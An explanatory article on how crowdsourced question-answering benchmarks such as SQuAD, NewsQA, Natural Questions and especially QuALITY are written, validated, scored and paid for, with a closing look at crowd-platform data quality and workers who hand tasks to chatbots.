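# How crowdsourced question-answering benchmarks are built and checked

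## What a crowdsourced question-answering benchmark is

A question-answering benchmark is a set of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to score AI systems. A system receives each question, usually with a text to read, and the researchers report how many of its answers match the agreed ones. Benchmark builders often pay annotators to write questions, answer them, or judge other annotators' work. Many builders hire through open online platforms, where annotators are called crowd workers. In *QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey of the field, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021) say that crowdsourcing made possible the surge of language datasets between 2013 and 2020. They count more than 80 new question-answering datasets in the two years before they wrote.

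A system's score depends on what the crowd workers did. If the agreed answer to a question is wrong, a system that answers correctly loses the point. A high score also isn't evidence that a system read the text if a careful guesser could find the answers without it.

### The parts of an item

An item, or single entry in a benchmark, has up to five parts: a source text, a question about it, a gold answer, supporting evidence, and a scoring rule. The gold answer is the one researchers count as correct when they score a system, and all the gold answers together form the answer key. Supporting evidence, when included, is the sentences or table in the source text that justify the gold answer. The scoring rule turns a system's answer into a number.

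Only some benchmarks record supporting evidence. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark made from real Google searches, had annotators mark the evidence before the short answer. An annotator first judged, without seeing the Wikipedia page, whether the question was a clear request for factual information. If it was, the annotator looked for the smallest block of the page, typically a paragraph or a table, from which a reader could infer the whole answer, and then picked out a short answer inside that block. Annotators found a suitable block for 49% of the questions and a short answer for 36%. So for roughly one question in eight, the page held an answer that annotators could not reduce to a name, a phrase, or a yes or no.

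### One question in three formats

Suppose the source text is this invented passage:

The Carrow Point lighthouse opened in 1884. Ada Finch lit its lamp by hand every evening until 1921, when the harbour board installed an electric light.

The question is why Ada Finch stopped lighting the lamp.

As a multiple-choice item, it might offer four options: the lighthouse closed; the harbour board installed an electric light; she moved inland; a storm broke the lamp. The second option scores one point and the others score none, so blind guessing earns 25% on average. The writer can also ask about things the text only implies, which Rogers and colleagues count as the main advantage of the format. Wrong options are the hardest part to write. The passage doesn't mention a storm or a move inland, so a system that only looked for shared words would discard both.

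In the copied-span format, the system must return a stretch of the source text. A question of this type is an extractive question. Here the gold answer is "the harbour board installed an electric light", and there are two usual measures, both of which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, applied to the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Exact match gives a point only for the same string, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision is the share of the system's words that occur in the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold answer's words that the system returned, and

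F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the system returns "an electric light", both of its counted words are in the gold answer (precision 1) and it has found two of the gold answer's five (recall 0.4), so F1 is about 0.57, which seems fair for a slightly short answer. The wrong answer "the harbour board" gets the same score because it also contains two of the five words.

Free text is the most natural answer format for people and the hardest to score. A system might correctly answer "Electricity had made the job unnecessary" without using any word from the gold answer, and exact match and F1 would both give it zero. Scoring free text therefore requires judging its meaning, and builders now often use a language model to do this. The model takes the question, the gold answer and the system's answer, and labels the system's answer correct or incorrect.

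How much this matters depends on the systems under test. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, collected answers from eight language models on four extractive benchmarks and labelled 1,288 of them by hand. The correlation with the human labels, where 1 would be perfect, averaged 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, against 0.85 for the best model acting as judge. The 0.22 probably makes exact match look worse than it is, because the hand-labelled sample seems to lean towards awkward cases. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the sample matched the gold answer exactly, although the model matched exactly on 61% of the questions in one of the four benchmarks. The ranking of the three methods is still easy to believe, since these models tend to add words, and even a percent sign after a bare number is enough to fail an exact match. Model judges can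 also handle list answers. For *ListQA* (2026), human graders marked 3,313 list entries from three models, and F1 scores computed from a model judge's labels correlated 0.965 with those computed from the graders' labels.

A model judge still works from the gold answer, however, so a better scoring rule does nothing for a bad answer key.

### The pipeline, and SQuAD as its founding example

Most builders work in the same order. They choose the texts, recruit and screen annotators, and have some of them, called writers, compose questions and a first answer to each. Different annotators, called validators, then answer or judge what the writers wrote. The builders filter out what failed, measure a human baseline (the score people reach on the benchmark) and release the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds two steps before any hiring. Builders first define precisely what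 annotators are to do, then write guidelines with worked examples and revise them with a small pilot group.

Rajpurkar and three colleagues at Stanford University published SQuAD in 2016, and it made this method standard. Before it, researchers could choose between small sets of good questions, such as MCTest with 2,640, and huge sets made by a program that blanked out names in news summaries. SQuAD had 107,785 questions, all written by people.

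Rajpurkar and colleagues took the texts from Wikipedia. They ranked articles by how prominently other articles link to them and drew 536 at random from the top 10,000. They then split these into paragraphs and dropped any under 500 characters, which left 23,215. They recruited workers through Daemo, a research platform that drew its workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk is a marketplace for small online tasks, which Amazon scheduled to close on September 30, 2026. Workers had to be in the United States or Canada and to have done at least 1,000 earlier tasks, with 97% of them accepted.

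Each worker then went through an article one paragraph at a time, with instructions to spend about four minutes on each. The worker typed up to five questions per paragraph and highlighted the shortest piece of the paragraph that answered each one. The instructions called for hard questions in the worker's own words, and the interface blocked copying and pasting. Even so, Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed three years later that SQuAD's writers often borrowed part of the paragraph in their questions.

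For the development and test sets, which came from a fifth of the articles, at least two more workers answered each question. They saw the question and the paragraphs but not the first answer. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one of them marked the question unanswerable. A system gets credit for matching any of the answers, so it still earns points for repeating a mistaken first answer. The training questions, which are the large majority, have only one answer each, from one worker. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 development questions by hand and, in 6.1% of them, disagreed with the workers' answer or found no unique answer.

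The same extra answers supplied the human baseline. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer to each question as if a system had produced it and scored it against the others. On the test set, people reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most mismatches were over how much text to highlight, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". The best system in the paper reached 51.0% F1. The human figure depends heavily on method. On the development set, Rajpurkar and colleagues measured 90.5% F1. In *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) used a different procedure on SQuAD and got 80.7%. Because these estimates differ by about ten points, the date on which systems "passed humans" depends partly on which one is used.

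That date has long passed by any of these measures. On SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 version that added unanswerable questions, Stanford University lists human performance at 89.5% F1 and a system from June 2021 at 93.2%. SQuAD now matters as a template for other benchmarks. *KorQuAD1.0*, a Korean benchmark from 2019 with more than 70,000 questions, followed most of the steps used to build SQuAD. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave the SQuAD paper one of its 2026 Test-of-Time awards.

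### Three decisions and what limits them

Builders who follow the template still have to decide who writes, who checks, and how much text each person sees. SQuAD, NewsQA and Natural Questions all pair questions with passages from a given page, but they differ in each of these respects.

| Benchmark | Who writes | Who checks | How much text each person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (2016) | One crowd worker writes the question and marks the first answer | At least two more workers answer again, in the development and test sets only | Writers see one Wikipedia paragraph at a time |
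| NewsQA (2016) | One group of workers writes questions, a second group answers them | A third group picks the best answer where the second group disagreed | Writers see a headline and summary points; everyone else sees the whole news article |
| Natural Questions (2019) | Google users, who were only searching; about 50 annotators supply the answers | Five annotators answer each development and test question; four experts review a sample | A whole Wikipedia page |

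NewsQA has different people write and answer its questions to reduce the writers' cognitive load, the amount a person must hold in mind at once to do a task. A SQuAD writer has to understand a paragraph, think of a question, phrase it in fresh words and locate its answer, all within a minute or so. Trischler and colleagues accepted that splitting this work raises the total load, because somebody else must then read the article and understand a stranger's question. They hoped that writers who no longer had to find answers would ask more complex questions. Writers who have not seen the article also cannot reword its sentences, though they sometimes ask for things it does not contain. For 9.5% of NewsQA's questions, people agreed that the article has no answer.

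Money, time and attention limit how these benchmarks are built and checked. SQuAD's question writers earned $9 an hour, so if they kept to four minutes a paragraph, the questions took about 1,550 hours and cost roughly $14,000 in pay, or 60 cents a paragraph. Longer texts quickly raise the cost. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes to read a 5,000-word article, which at SQuAD's rate costs $3 before they write any questions. Each extra check requires another reading. In Natural Questions, an annotation took 80 seconds on average, so one pass over the 307,373 training questions takes about 6,800 hours. This partly explains why the training questions got one annotation each and only the 15,672 development and test questions got five.

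Smaller recent benchmarks do not necessarily take less work per item. For *OmniToM* (2026), a test of whether models can track what the characters in a story believe, 11 annotators worked about 1,100 hours, mostly on defining the task, trying it out and settling disagreements. A language-model pipeline then annotated the 895 stories, and the builders did no separate human audit of the finished set.

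Builders can budget for workers' hours more easily than for their attention. A tired or indifferent worker can write a question that looks normal, and the builder finds the problem only by paying someone else to check it. Trischler and colleagues cited uninterested and malicious workers as a reason for adding a third group of workers, who had to look again at 43.2% of the questions.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

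Most of what is known about these choices comes from the benchmark builders' own papers, which describe the methods used and their results but cannot show what another method would have produced from the same texts. Trischler and colleagues labelled 1,000 questions from each benchmark and found that 33.9% of NewsQA's needed inference or the combining of several sentences, against 20.5% of SQuAD's. That fits their expectation about question writers, but NewsQA uses whole news stories and SQuAD uses single encyclopedia paragraphs, so longer texts alone might account for the gap.

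Builders also leave out details of how their data was annotated. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in language research, after testing it against labels that people had agreed on. Papers stated how annotators were found for 90.4% of the tasks, but described annotator training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for 34.1%. Annotators may have been trained even when a paper does not mention it, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out, but without that information a reader cannot trace a benchmark's faults to their source.

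Agreement statistics measure how often independent annotators give the same answer, but annotators can agree on a wrong one. Controlled experiments come closest to showing how the collection method affects the data, which builders' accounts leave open. In these experiments, researchers collect questions on the same texts in two different ways and compare the results, usually on a much smaller scale than a real benchmark. Other researchers search finished datasets for patterns that give answers away, though finding such a shortcut is easier than tracing it to a particular instruction or annotator.

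Finally, researchers can check a published benchmark's answer key. Ho and colleagues had to do a little of this before they could compare scoring rules. They dropped 39 of the 200 questions they sampled because they judged the gold answer to be wrong. Two of the researchers made these judgments, with one person assessing each question. If their sample leaned towards questions where systems and the answer key disagree, it would overrepresent wrong gold answers, so the true rate across the four benchmarks would probably be lower than one in five.

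## One benchmark followed from hiring to release: QuALITY

QuALITY is a benchmark of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts, which average 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Pang, Parrish and colleagues built it at New York University, and their paper, *QuALITY* (2021), describes the process in detail, including the title of the job advert and the size of each bonus. Few benchmark builders publish this much detail, so QuALITY is a good case to follow from hiring to release.

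QuALITY is meant to test whether a system understands a long text as a whole. The best-established benchmark of that kind was NarrativeQA, which uses books and film scripts averaging about 63,000 tokens. Its annotators wrote their questions from summaries, which kept the cost down. But more than 60% of the questions are "what" or "who" questions and fewer than 10% are "why" questions, and many of the works are so famous that language models are trained on discussions of them. QuALITY required both the question writers and the validators who settled the answers to read the whole text.

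### The texts

Of the 381 texts, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. Another 66 are articles from *Slate* magazine, and 30 are other non-fiction. All have licences that allow redistribution, so the release includes the texts. Pang and colleagues also tried transcripts of everyday conversations, but gave up after showing 12 to the writers, who could think of almost no difficult questions about them.

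QuALITY limits each text to 6,000 words. About 40% of the Gutenberg stories were much longer, so the researchers shortened them and checked by hand that no cut fell in the middle of a paragraph. As a result, over 100 of the 381 texts probably stop before the story ends. Writers and validators saw the same shortened version, so the answer key fits the text a system is given. The cut matters more for questions about a story's theme or about what comes next, such as "What will happen next to Jery?", a question in the training set. If the full story continues differently from what the annotators expected, a system that has memorized it could be marked wrong for an answer that matches the real ending.

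### Hiring and paying the writers

Pang and colleagues looked for writers on Upwork, a platform where freelancers apply for advertised jobs. They titled the job "Writing college-level reading comprehension questions" and opened it to freelancers in the United States. They also sent invitations to teachers, writers and people with degrees in subjects such as literature and philosophy. In two weeks they received 104 applications. They gave 26 applicants a paid trial and hired 15. Two months later they advertised again to expand the dataset, received 65 applications, gave 11 people a trial and hired 7. In all, they hired 22 of 169 applicants.

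The trial took about two hours and paid $30 whether or not the applicant got the job. Applicants read the instructions and a sample text with ten example questions, each with an explanation of what made it good or bad. They then wrote ten questions about a new text. Three of the researchers checked whether the marked answers were right, whether the questions were clear, and whether answering them required reading more than a few sentences of the text. Of the 22 people hired, 15 had a degree in a relevant subject and 11 had taught English or literature at a high school or college.

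Each writer wrote ten questions per text, with four answer options per question. Two writers worked on every text, so each text had 20 questions before any checking. Writers worked in three rounds, with about six texts per writer in the first and 20 to 30 in the last.

Two sets of validators then worked on each question. Untimed validators read the whole text and answered at their own pace, while timed validators had 45 seconds with the text. Writers earned $12.50 per text plus $1.20 for every question that met all of these conditions:

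- most untimed validators chose the writer's answer;
- most untimed validators judged the question answerable and unambiguous;
- most timed validators got it wrong.

A bonus for difficulty alone would have rewarded vague questions, which people easily get wrong. Because the bonus also required agreement and clarity, the difficulty had to come from the text. Writers earned the bonus on an average of 4.2 questions in ten, which brought their pay to $17.54 per text. They reported a median time of about 50 minutes per text, so they earned roughly $21 an hour. In the slides for a conference talk on *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2022) put the average reading time at 25 minutes, which leaves two or three minutes to write each question and its four options.

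After each round, the writers received the validators' judgments, including how much of the text each question seemed to need and which wrong option was the most tempting. Pang and colleagues dropped writers if fewer than 40% of their questions met all the bonus conditions and fewer than 75% met the two conditions on agreement and clarity. Two writers were dropped under this rule, two more missed deadlines badly, and two left by choice, so 16 finished all three rounds.

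### Finding the validators

The validators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace also used for SQuAD. They first had to pass a qualification task, which was open to workers with more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 98%. The task paid $5, plus another $5 for passing.

Workers read a text of about 3,000 words, answered ten questions about it, and judged the quality of each question. Two of the questions were deliberately ambiguous. To pass, a worker had to get at most one of the sound questions wrong, flag at least one of the ambiguous ones, and judge at least half of the sound questions to be sound. Pang and colleagues later found that one of the questions they had considered sound was also ambiguous, and left it out of the scoring. Of the 148 workers who took the test, 45 passed.

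Few reading tests require people to judge the quality of the questions, but that is a large part of a validator's job. The requirement to accept sound questions stops people from passing by calling everything ambiguous, but it is lenient, since a worker who rejected four sound questions out of eight could still qualify.

### The untimed check

QuALITY uses blind validation, meaning that validators answer before seeing the writer's answer. An untimed validator read one text and answered all 20 of its questions, so a single reading served them all. Each question came with three follow-ups:

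- Does it have a single best answer?
- How much of the text does a reader need to answer it?
- Which of the other options was the best decoy?

Each page had 80 prompts. Three validators answered all the prompts for each training text, and five did so for each text in the development and test sets.

The task paid $6.50, plus $0.50 for every question where the validator's answer and clarity verdict both matched the majority. With an average bonus of $8.13 and a working time of 50 to 60 minutes, validators earned about $16 an hour. If they spent about 25 of those minutes reading, they had roughly 20 to 25 seconds for each prompt. The bonus also rewarded predicting what other people would say. Validators judged the released questions clear in over 90% of individual verdicts, so a validator with doubts would usually earn more by not reporting them.

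Pang and colleagues dropped any worker whose accuracy fell below 75% in a round and replaced that worker's answers for the round. This removed 11 workers, most of them early on. The researchers also re-posted a text if a validator disagreed with the writers on at least 8 of its 20 questions (40%), assuming the validator had misunderstood something. For ten texts the disagreement persisted, so they kept every answer, suspecting that a writer had misread the text.

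Replacing the outliers is a reasonable way to catch careless work, but it favours the writers because it usually removed anyone who often disagreed with them, even for good reasons. The untimed validators' answers agreed well, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), though these rules may have raised that figure.

### The 45-second check

Timed validators first saw the question and its options, without the text and with no time limit. When they pressed a button, the text appeared for 40 seconds. They could skim it or look for words with the browser's search function. The text then disappeared, and they had five seconds to choose an answer. A missing answer counted as wrong.

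Each task had ten questions from different texts, including one catch question to check whether the worker was trying. A catch question might ask who spoke a certain line, which a worker could answer with a single search. Workers got 83.8% of these right. The task paid $2.25 plus $0.20 per correct answer, or just over $17 an hour.

Pang and colleagues adapted this check from adversarial data collection, in which writers try to write questions that a model gets wrong. Models did so badly on QuALITY in 2021 that a writer would have learned very little from their failures. Questions chosen to defeat one model may also be a poor test of others. It is much easier for a writer to work out which questions a person with a search box would get wrong than which ones a model would.

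### Turning votes into labels

The writer's answer counts as one vote alongside the untimed validators' answers. An option becomes the gold answer only if it gets more than half of the votes. The question stays in the benchmark if it has a gold answer and most of the untimed validators called it answerable and unambiguous. It goes into the hard subset if at most two of its five timed validators picked the gold answer.

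| | Training set | Development and test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Untimed validators | 3 | 5 |
| Votes, with the writer's | 4 | 6 |
| Votes needed for a gold answer | 3 | 4 |
| Validators needed to confirm the writer's answer | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Validators needed to overrule it | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Timed validators who may be right on a "hard" question | at most 2 of 5 | at most 2 of 5 |

If three of five validators choose option B while the other two and the writer choose option C, the vote is tied three to three. No option has a majority, so the question is discarded. If the writer had chosen B, it would have had four of six votes and become the gold answer. The writer's vote can therefore block an answer that a narrow majority of validators prefers, but it can't make an answer gold if most validators reject it.

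Of the 7,620 questions the writers wrote, 6,737 (88.4%) were kept. For 274 of these, or about 4%, the gold answer differs from the writer's. Under the voting rule, this happened only when nearly all the validators overruled the writer, and questions where they only narrowly preferred another answer were dropped. The 4% is therefore a low estimate of how often writers got their own questions wrong.

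### The human baseline and the cost

To measure human accuracy, Pang and colleagues drew 20 texts at random, with 367 questions, and had three new annotators answer each question. The majority answer matched the gold answer on 93.5% of all questions, 89.1% of hard ones and 97.0% of easy ones. One careful reader would probably do a little worse than this majority vote. With 367 questions, the sampling error on the overall score is about 2.5 points either way. The three scores imply that only about 160 of the questions were hard, so the 89.1% could be off by about 5 points.

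Each released question cost $9.10, including the cost of the ones that failed, so the whole set cost about $61,000. Writing cost $2.10 per question written, after Upwork's fees, while SQuAD's writers earned roughly 13 cents a question. Based on the published pay rates, the timed check cost about $1.80 per question and the untimed check about $3.10, so checking cost more than twice as much as writing. Together, writing and checking cost about $8 per surviving question, and platform fees and repeated work probably account for the rest.

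### What "hard" measures

Timed validators improved with practice, answering 39.5% of the writers' questions correctly in the first round and 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues think the validators had found better ways to search the passages. The questions also changed between rounds, but the writers were getting feedback and bonuses meant to make their questions harder, which should have lowered the scores.

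The label therefore depends on when validators checked the question. If the five validators answer independently, a question of exactly average difficulty would get the hard label 69% of the time at first-round accuracy, but only 35% of the time at last-round accuracy. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true shift was probably smaller. Still, a question that earned its writer a bonus in the first round might have earned nothing in the last. Luck also affects the label. If all five validators guess blindly, at least three will be right about one time in ten, and the question will count as easy.

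People with unlimited time made more mistakes on questions labeled hard, and so did every kind of model that Pang and colleagues tried. Even a model that saw only the questions and options scored 43.3% overall but 38.2% on the hard subset, where random guessing would score 25%. One likely reason for the drop is that timed validators could study the options for as long as they liked, so questions whose wording gave the answer away tended to end up in the easy half. Picking the option that shares the most words with the text scores 26.6%, barely better than guessing. The share of hard questions also varies by genre, at 55% for Gutenberg and 40% for *Slate*.

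The claim that these questions need the whole text is harder to support. Untimed validators rated 26.1% of hard questions as needing at least a third of the text, only slightly more than the 21.7% of easy ones. The median alpha for this follow-up question was 0.12, barely better than chance, so the ratings can't settle the matter. The issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The 45-second check tests whether people can find an answer quickly, but an answer can be hard to find and still depend on only two sentences.

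Pang and colleagues used models to test whether the questions require reasoning over the full text. They searched the text using the correct answer as the query, and gave each model the roughly 300 words this selected. The best model scored 78.3% on the development set, about 15 points below people, and they took this as evidence that the questions do require such reasoning. But the models of 2021 were weak at reading comprehension, and would have fallen short of people even with the right passage.

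Newer models allow a better test of whether the questions require the whole text. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the whole text for all 2,086 development questions, and it scored 91.2%. Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal (2026), in *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries*, gave GPT-4o only about 2,000 tokens per question, in short pieces selected by a search program, and it scored 86.4% on the same questions. With well under half of an average text, GPT-4o scored about five points lower. Most of the questions don't seem to require the whole text, though they may still require a reader to combine information, since the pieces can come from different parts of a story.

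### Scores since 2021

The best model in the original paper, a version of DeBERTaV3 that read extracts, reached 55.4%. The public leaderboard on the *QuALITY* page of NYU MLL, a language research group, was last updated in September 2024. Its top system pairs GPT-4o with a search program and scores 83.1%, ten points below people. That gap reflects who submitted results more than what models could do. When Laitenberger and colleagues gave a November 2024 version of GPT-4o the whole text, it nearly matched the human score.

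A forecasting question shows the same problem. In February 2022, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the record as of January 1, 2025, in *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022). An SAT-style score subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so that blind guessing averages zero. The median of 36 forecasters was 80.6, or about 85% accuracy. The question resolved at 69.7, the same as the top score on the leaderboard. But GPT-4o made only about 184 mistakes on the development set when given the whole text. Even if all of those mistakes were on the 1,065 hard questions, it would have answered 83% of them correctly, for an SAT-style score of about 77. The forecasters were probably more accurate about models than the official result suggests.

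Two more results from late 2026 include scores on the hard questions. Jayraj and colleagues ran GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 369 questions from the first 20 development texts. In *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, Singh and Weems (2026) tested a Claude model from Anthropic on 179 questions.

| Who or what answered | Text seen | Questions | All (%) | Hard (%) |
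|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority of three (Pang and colleagues) | whole | 367 | 93.5 | 89.1 |
| DeBERTaV3, 2021 (Pang and colleagues) | about 300 words | 2,128 | 55.4 | 46.1 |
| Top of the leaderboard, 2024 (NYU MLL) | selected pieces | 2,128 | 83.1 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o (Laitenberger and colleagues) | whole | 2,086 | 91.2 | at least 83 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Jayraj and colleagues) | 2,000 tokens | 369 | 85.4 | 77.4 |
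| GPT-4o (Jayraj and colleagues) | 2,000 tokens | 369 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Claude (Singh and Weems) | whole | 179 | 79.3 | 78.3 |

The hard subset still separates weaker models from stronger ones. GPT-4o beats GPT-4o-mini by 7.6 points on all 369 questions and by 12.5 points on the 159 hard ones. The subset no longer clearly separates strong models from people, since GPT-4o's 89.9% about matches the human 89.1%. This sample is easier than the full development set, where the same setup scored 86.4%, so GPT-4o's hard score on the full set is probably lower. Even so, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model reading the whole text has only a few points left to gain, some of them on questions where the answer key is wrong.

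Claude's scores are odd because it does about as well on hard questions as on the rest, and worse overall than GPT-4o. Singh and Weems don't say which version of Claude they tested, and with 179 questions the sampling error is about 6 points either way. In the same experiment, the score was 81.0% with 1,500 tokens of selected text, no worse than with the full text.

How a system finds its evidence can affect its score more than which model reads that evidence. In *Narrative Knowledge Weaver*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 2,523 QuALITY questions with six ways of selecting material from the texts, and its accuracy ranged from 64% to 86%. A QuALITY score is therefore of little use for judging a model without a description of what the model read.

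The newer results also come from questions whose answers anyone can download. Pang and colleagues released the training and development answers and kept back only the test answers, which they use to score leaderboard submissions. A recent model may have seen the public answers in training, and the scores above can't rule that out.

Researchers now use QuALITY for purposes its builders did not plan. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which models get a question with the title and author of the work but not the text, so the score reflects what they remember. Researchers also use QuALITY in experiments on AI debate, where AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge. The debaters can quote a text that the judge lacks, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites earlier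 warnings that this advantage limits what such experiments can show about debate in general. Several of QuALITY's builders later reused its stories. In *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) used them for a summarisation task and found that automatic scoring methods were weak indicators of a summary's quality.

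## How annotators are recruited, screened and paid

QuALITY's builders hired freelancers to write questions and crowd workers to check them. Other builders use students, domain experts, employees of data vendors (companies that sell annotation work), or volunteers who become co-authors. Cohen, Merhav and colleagues (2025) recruited native Hebrew speakers for the 30,147 questions in *HeQ* through Prolific, an open platform that caters to academic researchers. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduced MADQA, a set of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents. Its builders contracted a vendor whose full-time employees had labelled questions about PDFs before. Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperBrowseComp*, present 423 very hard web-search questions in 13 languages. They made every annotator who contributed significantly a co-author.

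| Source | What builders get | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Open platforms (HeQ) | Hundreds of people within days, and easy replacement of anyone who does badly | At least $8 an hour on Prolific, plus a lot of screening |
| Freelancers (QuALITY's writers) | People with a relevant degree or job, whom the builders pick one by one | About $21 an hour, and weeks of reading applications |
| Students (HyperBrowseComp's human test-takers) | A known academic record, and supervision in person if needed | A narrow range of ages and backgrounds, and slow recruitment |
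| Vendor employees (MADQA) | Experienced full-time annotators, whom the vendor manages | Professional wages for every hour, plus the vendor's margin |
| Domain experts (MADQA's supervisor) | Rulings on cases that annotators can't settle | Scarce hours, so experts mostly supervise and review |
| Co-authors (HyperBrowseComp) | Skills that are hard to buy, such as native command of many languages | A share of the credit, and a small pool of people |

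Vendor employees may cost less than expected. MADQA took more than 1,200 hours of professional work, or at least 32 minutes per question. At the rate QuALITY's writers earned, that time would cost about $25,000, or $11 a question, before the vendor's margin. QuALITY cost $9.10 a question, and its builders had to find, test and manage the crowd themselves.

Aji and colleagues chose as test-takers top undergraduates from a computer science school and a business school who had scored above 90% on an exam made from older language-understanding datasets. The students answered 15 of 30 HyperBrowseComp questions correctly and spent a median of 55 minutes on each. This is a demanding human baseline, since a random sample of crowd workers would probably have done worse.

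Co-authors have a stake in the result. HyperBrowseComp's annotators met regularly to discuss unfinished questions, and the questions grew harder as the group learned where the leading models were weak. This is useful for a stress test, but a low score partly reflects how well the writers knew those models. Aji and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions don't resemble everyday searches.

### How much the open platforms differ

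Most tests of the open platforms come from psychology, where researchers use them to recruit people for questionnaires. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who reads both should agree with one and disagree with the other, so across a sample the two sets of answers should correlate negatively. In 2024 Kay ran the questionnaire on Prolific, on Connect (a rival platform from CloudResearch) and twice on Mechanical Turk. The second Mechanical Turk sample was limited to workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. The table counts only pairs with a statistically significant correlation.

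| Sample | People | Pairs that correlated negatively, as they should | Pairs that correlated positively | Positive pairs after removing careless people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | 100 | 21 of 27 | 0 | not applicable |
| Prolific | 100 | 23 of 27 | 0 | not applicable |
| Mechanical Turk, open to all | 400 | 0 | 26 of 27 | 18 of 27 |
| Mechanical Turk, with filters | 600 | 0 | 26 of 27 | 7 of 27 |

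Random clicking would have produced correlations near zero. Positive correlations appear because careless people tend to pick the same or nearly the same answer all the way down the page. Kay then removed anyone who answered faster than two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four catch questions. Even among the people who remained, only the pair of items about supporting the Democrats or the Republicans had a significantly negative correlation in either Mechanical Turk sample.

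Prolific's advantage depends on how strict the test is. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Prolific's data looks nearly free of problems. In *Caution when Crowdsourcing* (2025), only 43.34% of 345 Prolific participants produced high-quality data, against 9.89% of 354 on Mechanical Turk. Prolific features the 2025 study on its website and stands to gain from the comparison, but the figure for its own participants is unflattering.

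Mechanical Turk data used to be better. According to *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, early comparisons found it about as good as data from college students or commercial survey companies. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* cites early work in which personality scales were as reliable as in face-to-face studies, even when participants earned one cent. Later, *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (2021) compared five services in two studies with about 4,000 people in total. Without filters, only Prolific gave high-quality data on all the measures of attention, comprehension, honesty and reliability.

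Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, argue that researchers, rather than the platform, are responsible for data quality. Good online data takes a great deal of work and expertise, they say, and researchers who put this in can use Mechanical Turk well, though not necessarily more cheaply than a study in person. QuALITY partly supports this, since its builders found good validators on Mechanical Turk, though most applicants failed the test. On cost, however, Kay cites a 2023 study by Douglas and colleagues in which each high-quality participant cost $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $1.90 on Prolific, at the same base pay.

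These studies all used short questionnaires with no entry requirement beyond a filter. A benchmark builder who tests applicants and keeps the same people for months should get better work than the averages suggest. The averages still show how many applicants a builder has to screen.

### Workers who give the task to an AI model

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They recruited about 50 people on each platform, all in the United States and with approval rates above 98%, and recorded their keystrokes, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every free-text question, or admitted it. In the Prolific sample, 8% of people met at least one of these criteria, compared with 83.7%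 in the Mechanical Turk sample.

Xu and Malkin could not confirm any of these suspicions. The signs they used miss people who retype an AI answer by hand, and might wrongly flag someone who drafts replies in a word processor. Neither error is likely to explain the 75-point gap. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did, so some of those accounts may have belonged to the same person or group.

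The earliest estimates were lower. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI when summarising texts. Later, 34% of Prolific participants told Zhang and colleagues that they used AI for open-ended questions, whereas none of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted to it. Both results can be right, because Zhang and colleagues asked about people's habits and Xu and Malkin asked about one short survey.

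*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had seen answers they took to be AI-written. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who have probably run more studies and know better what to look for. Nine of the 155 said they had themselves used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

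When workers use chatbots, the harm to a question-answering benchmark depends on the worker's job. A writer who pastes the source text into a chatbot may submit a good question, but the benchmark will then test systems on questions that another system wrote. If a validator uses a chatbot, the builder pays for a second human opinion and gets a model's, so mistakes that models commonly make could enter the answer key as if a human had approved them. The human baseline would also measure the chatbot's performance instead of people's.

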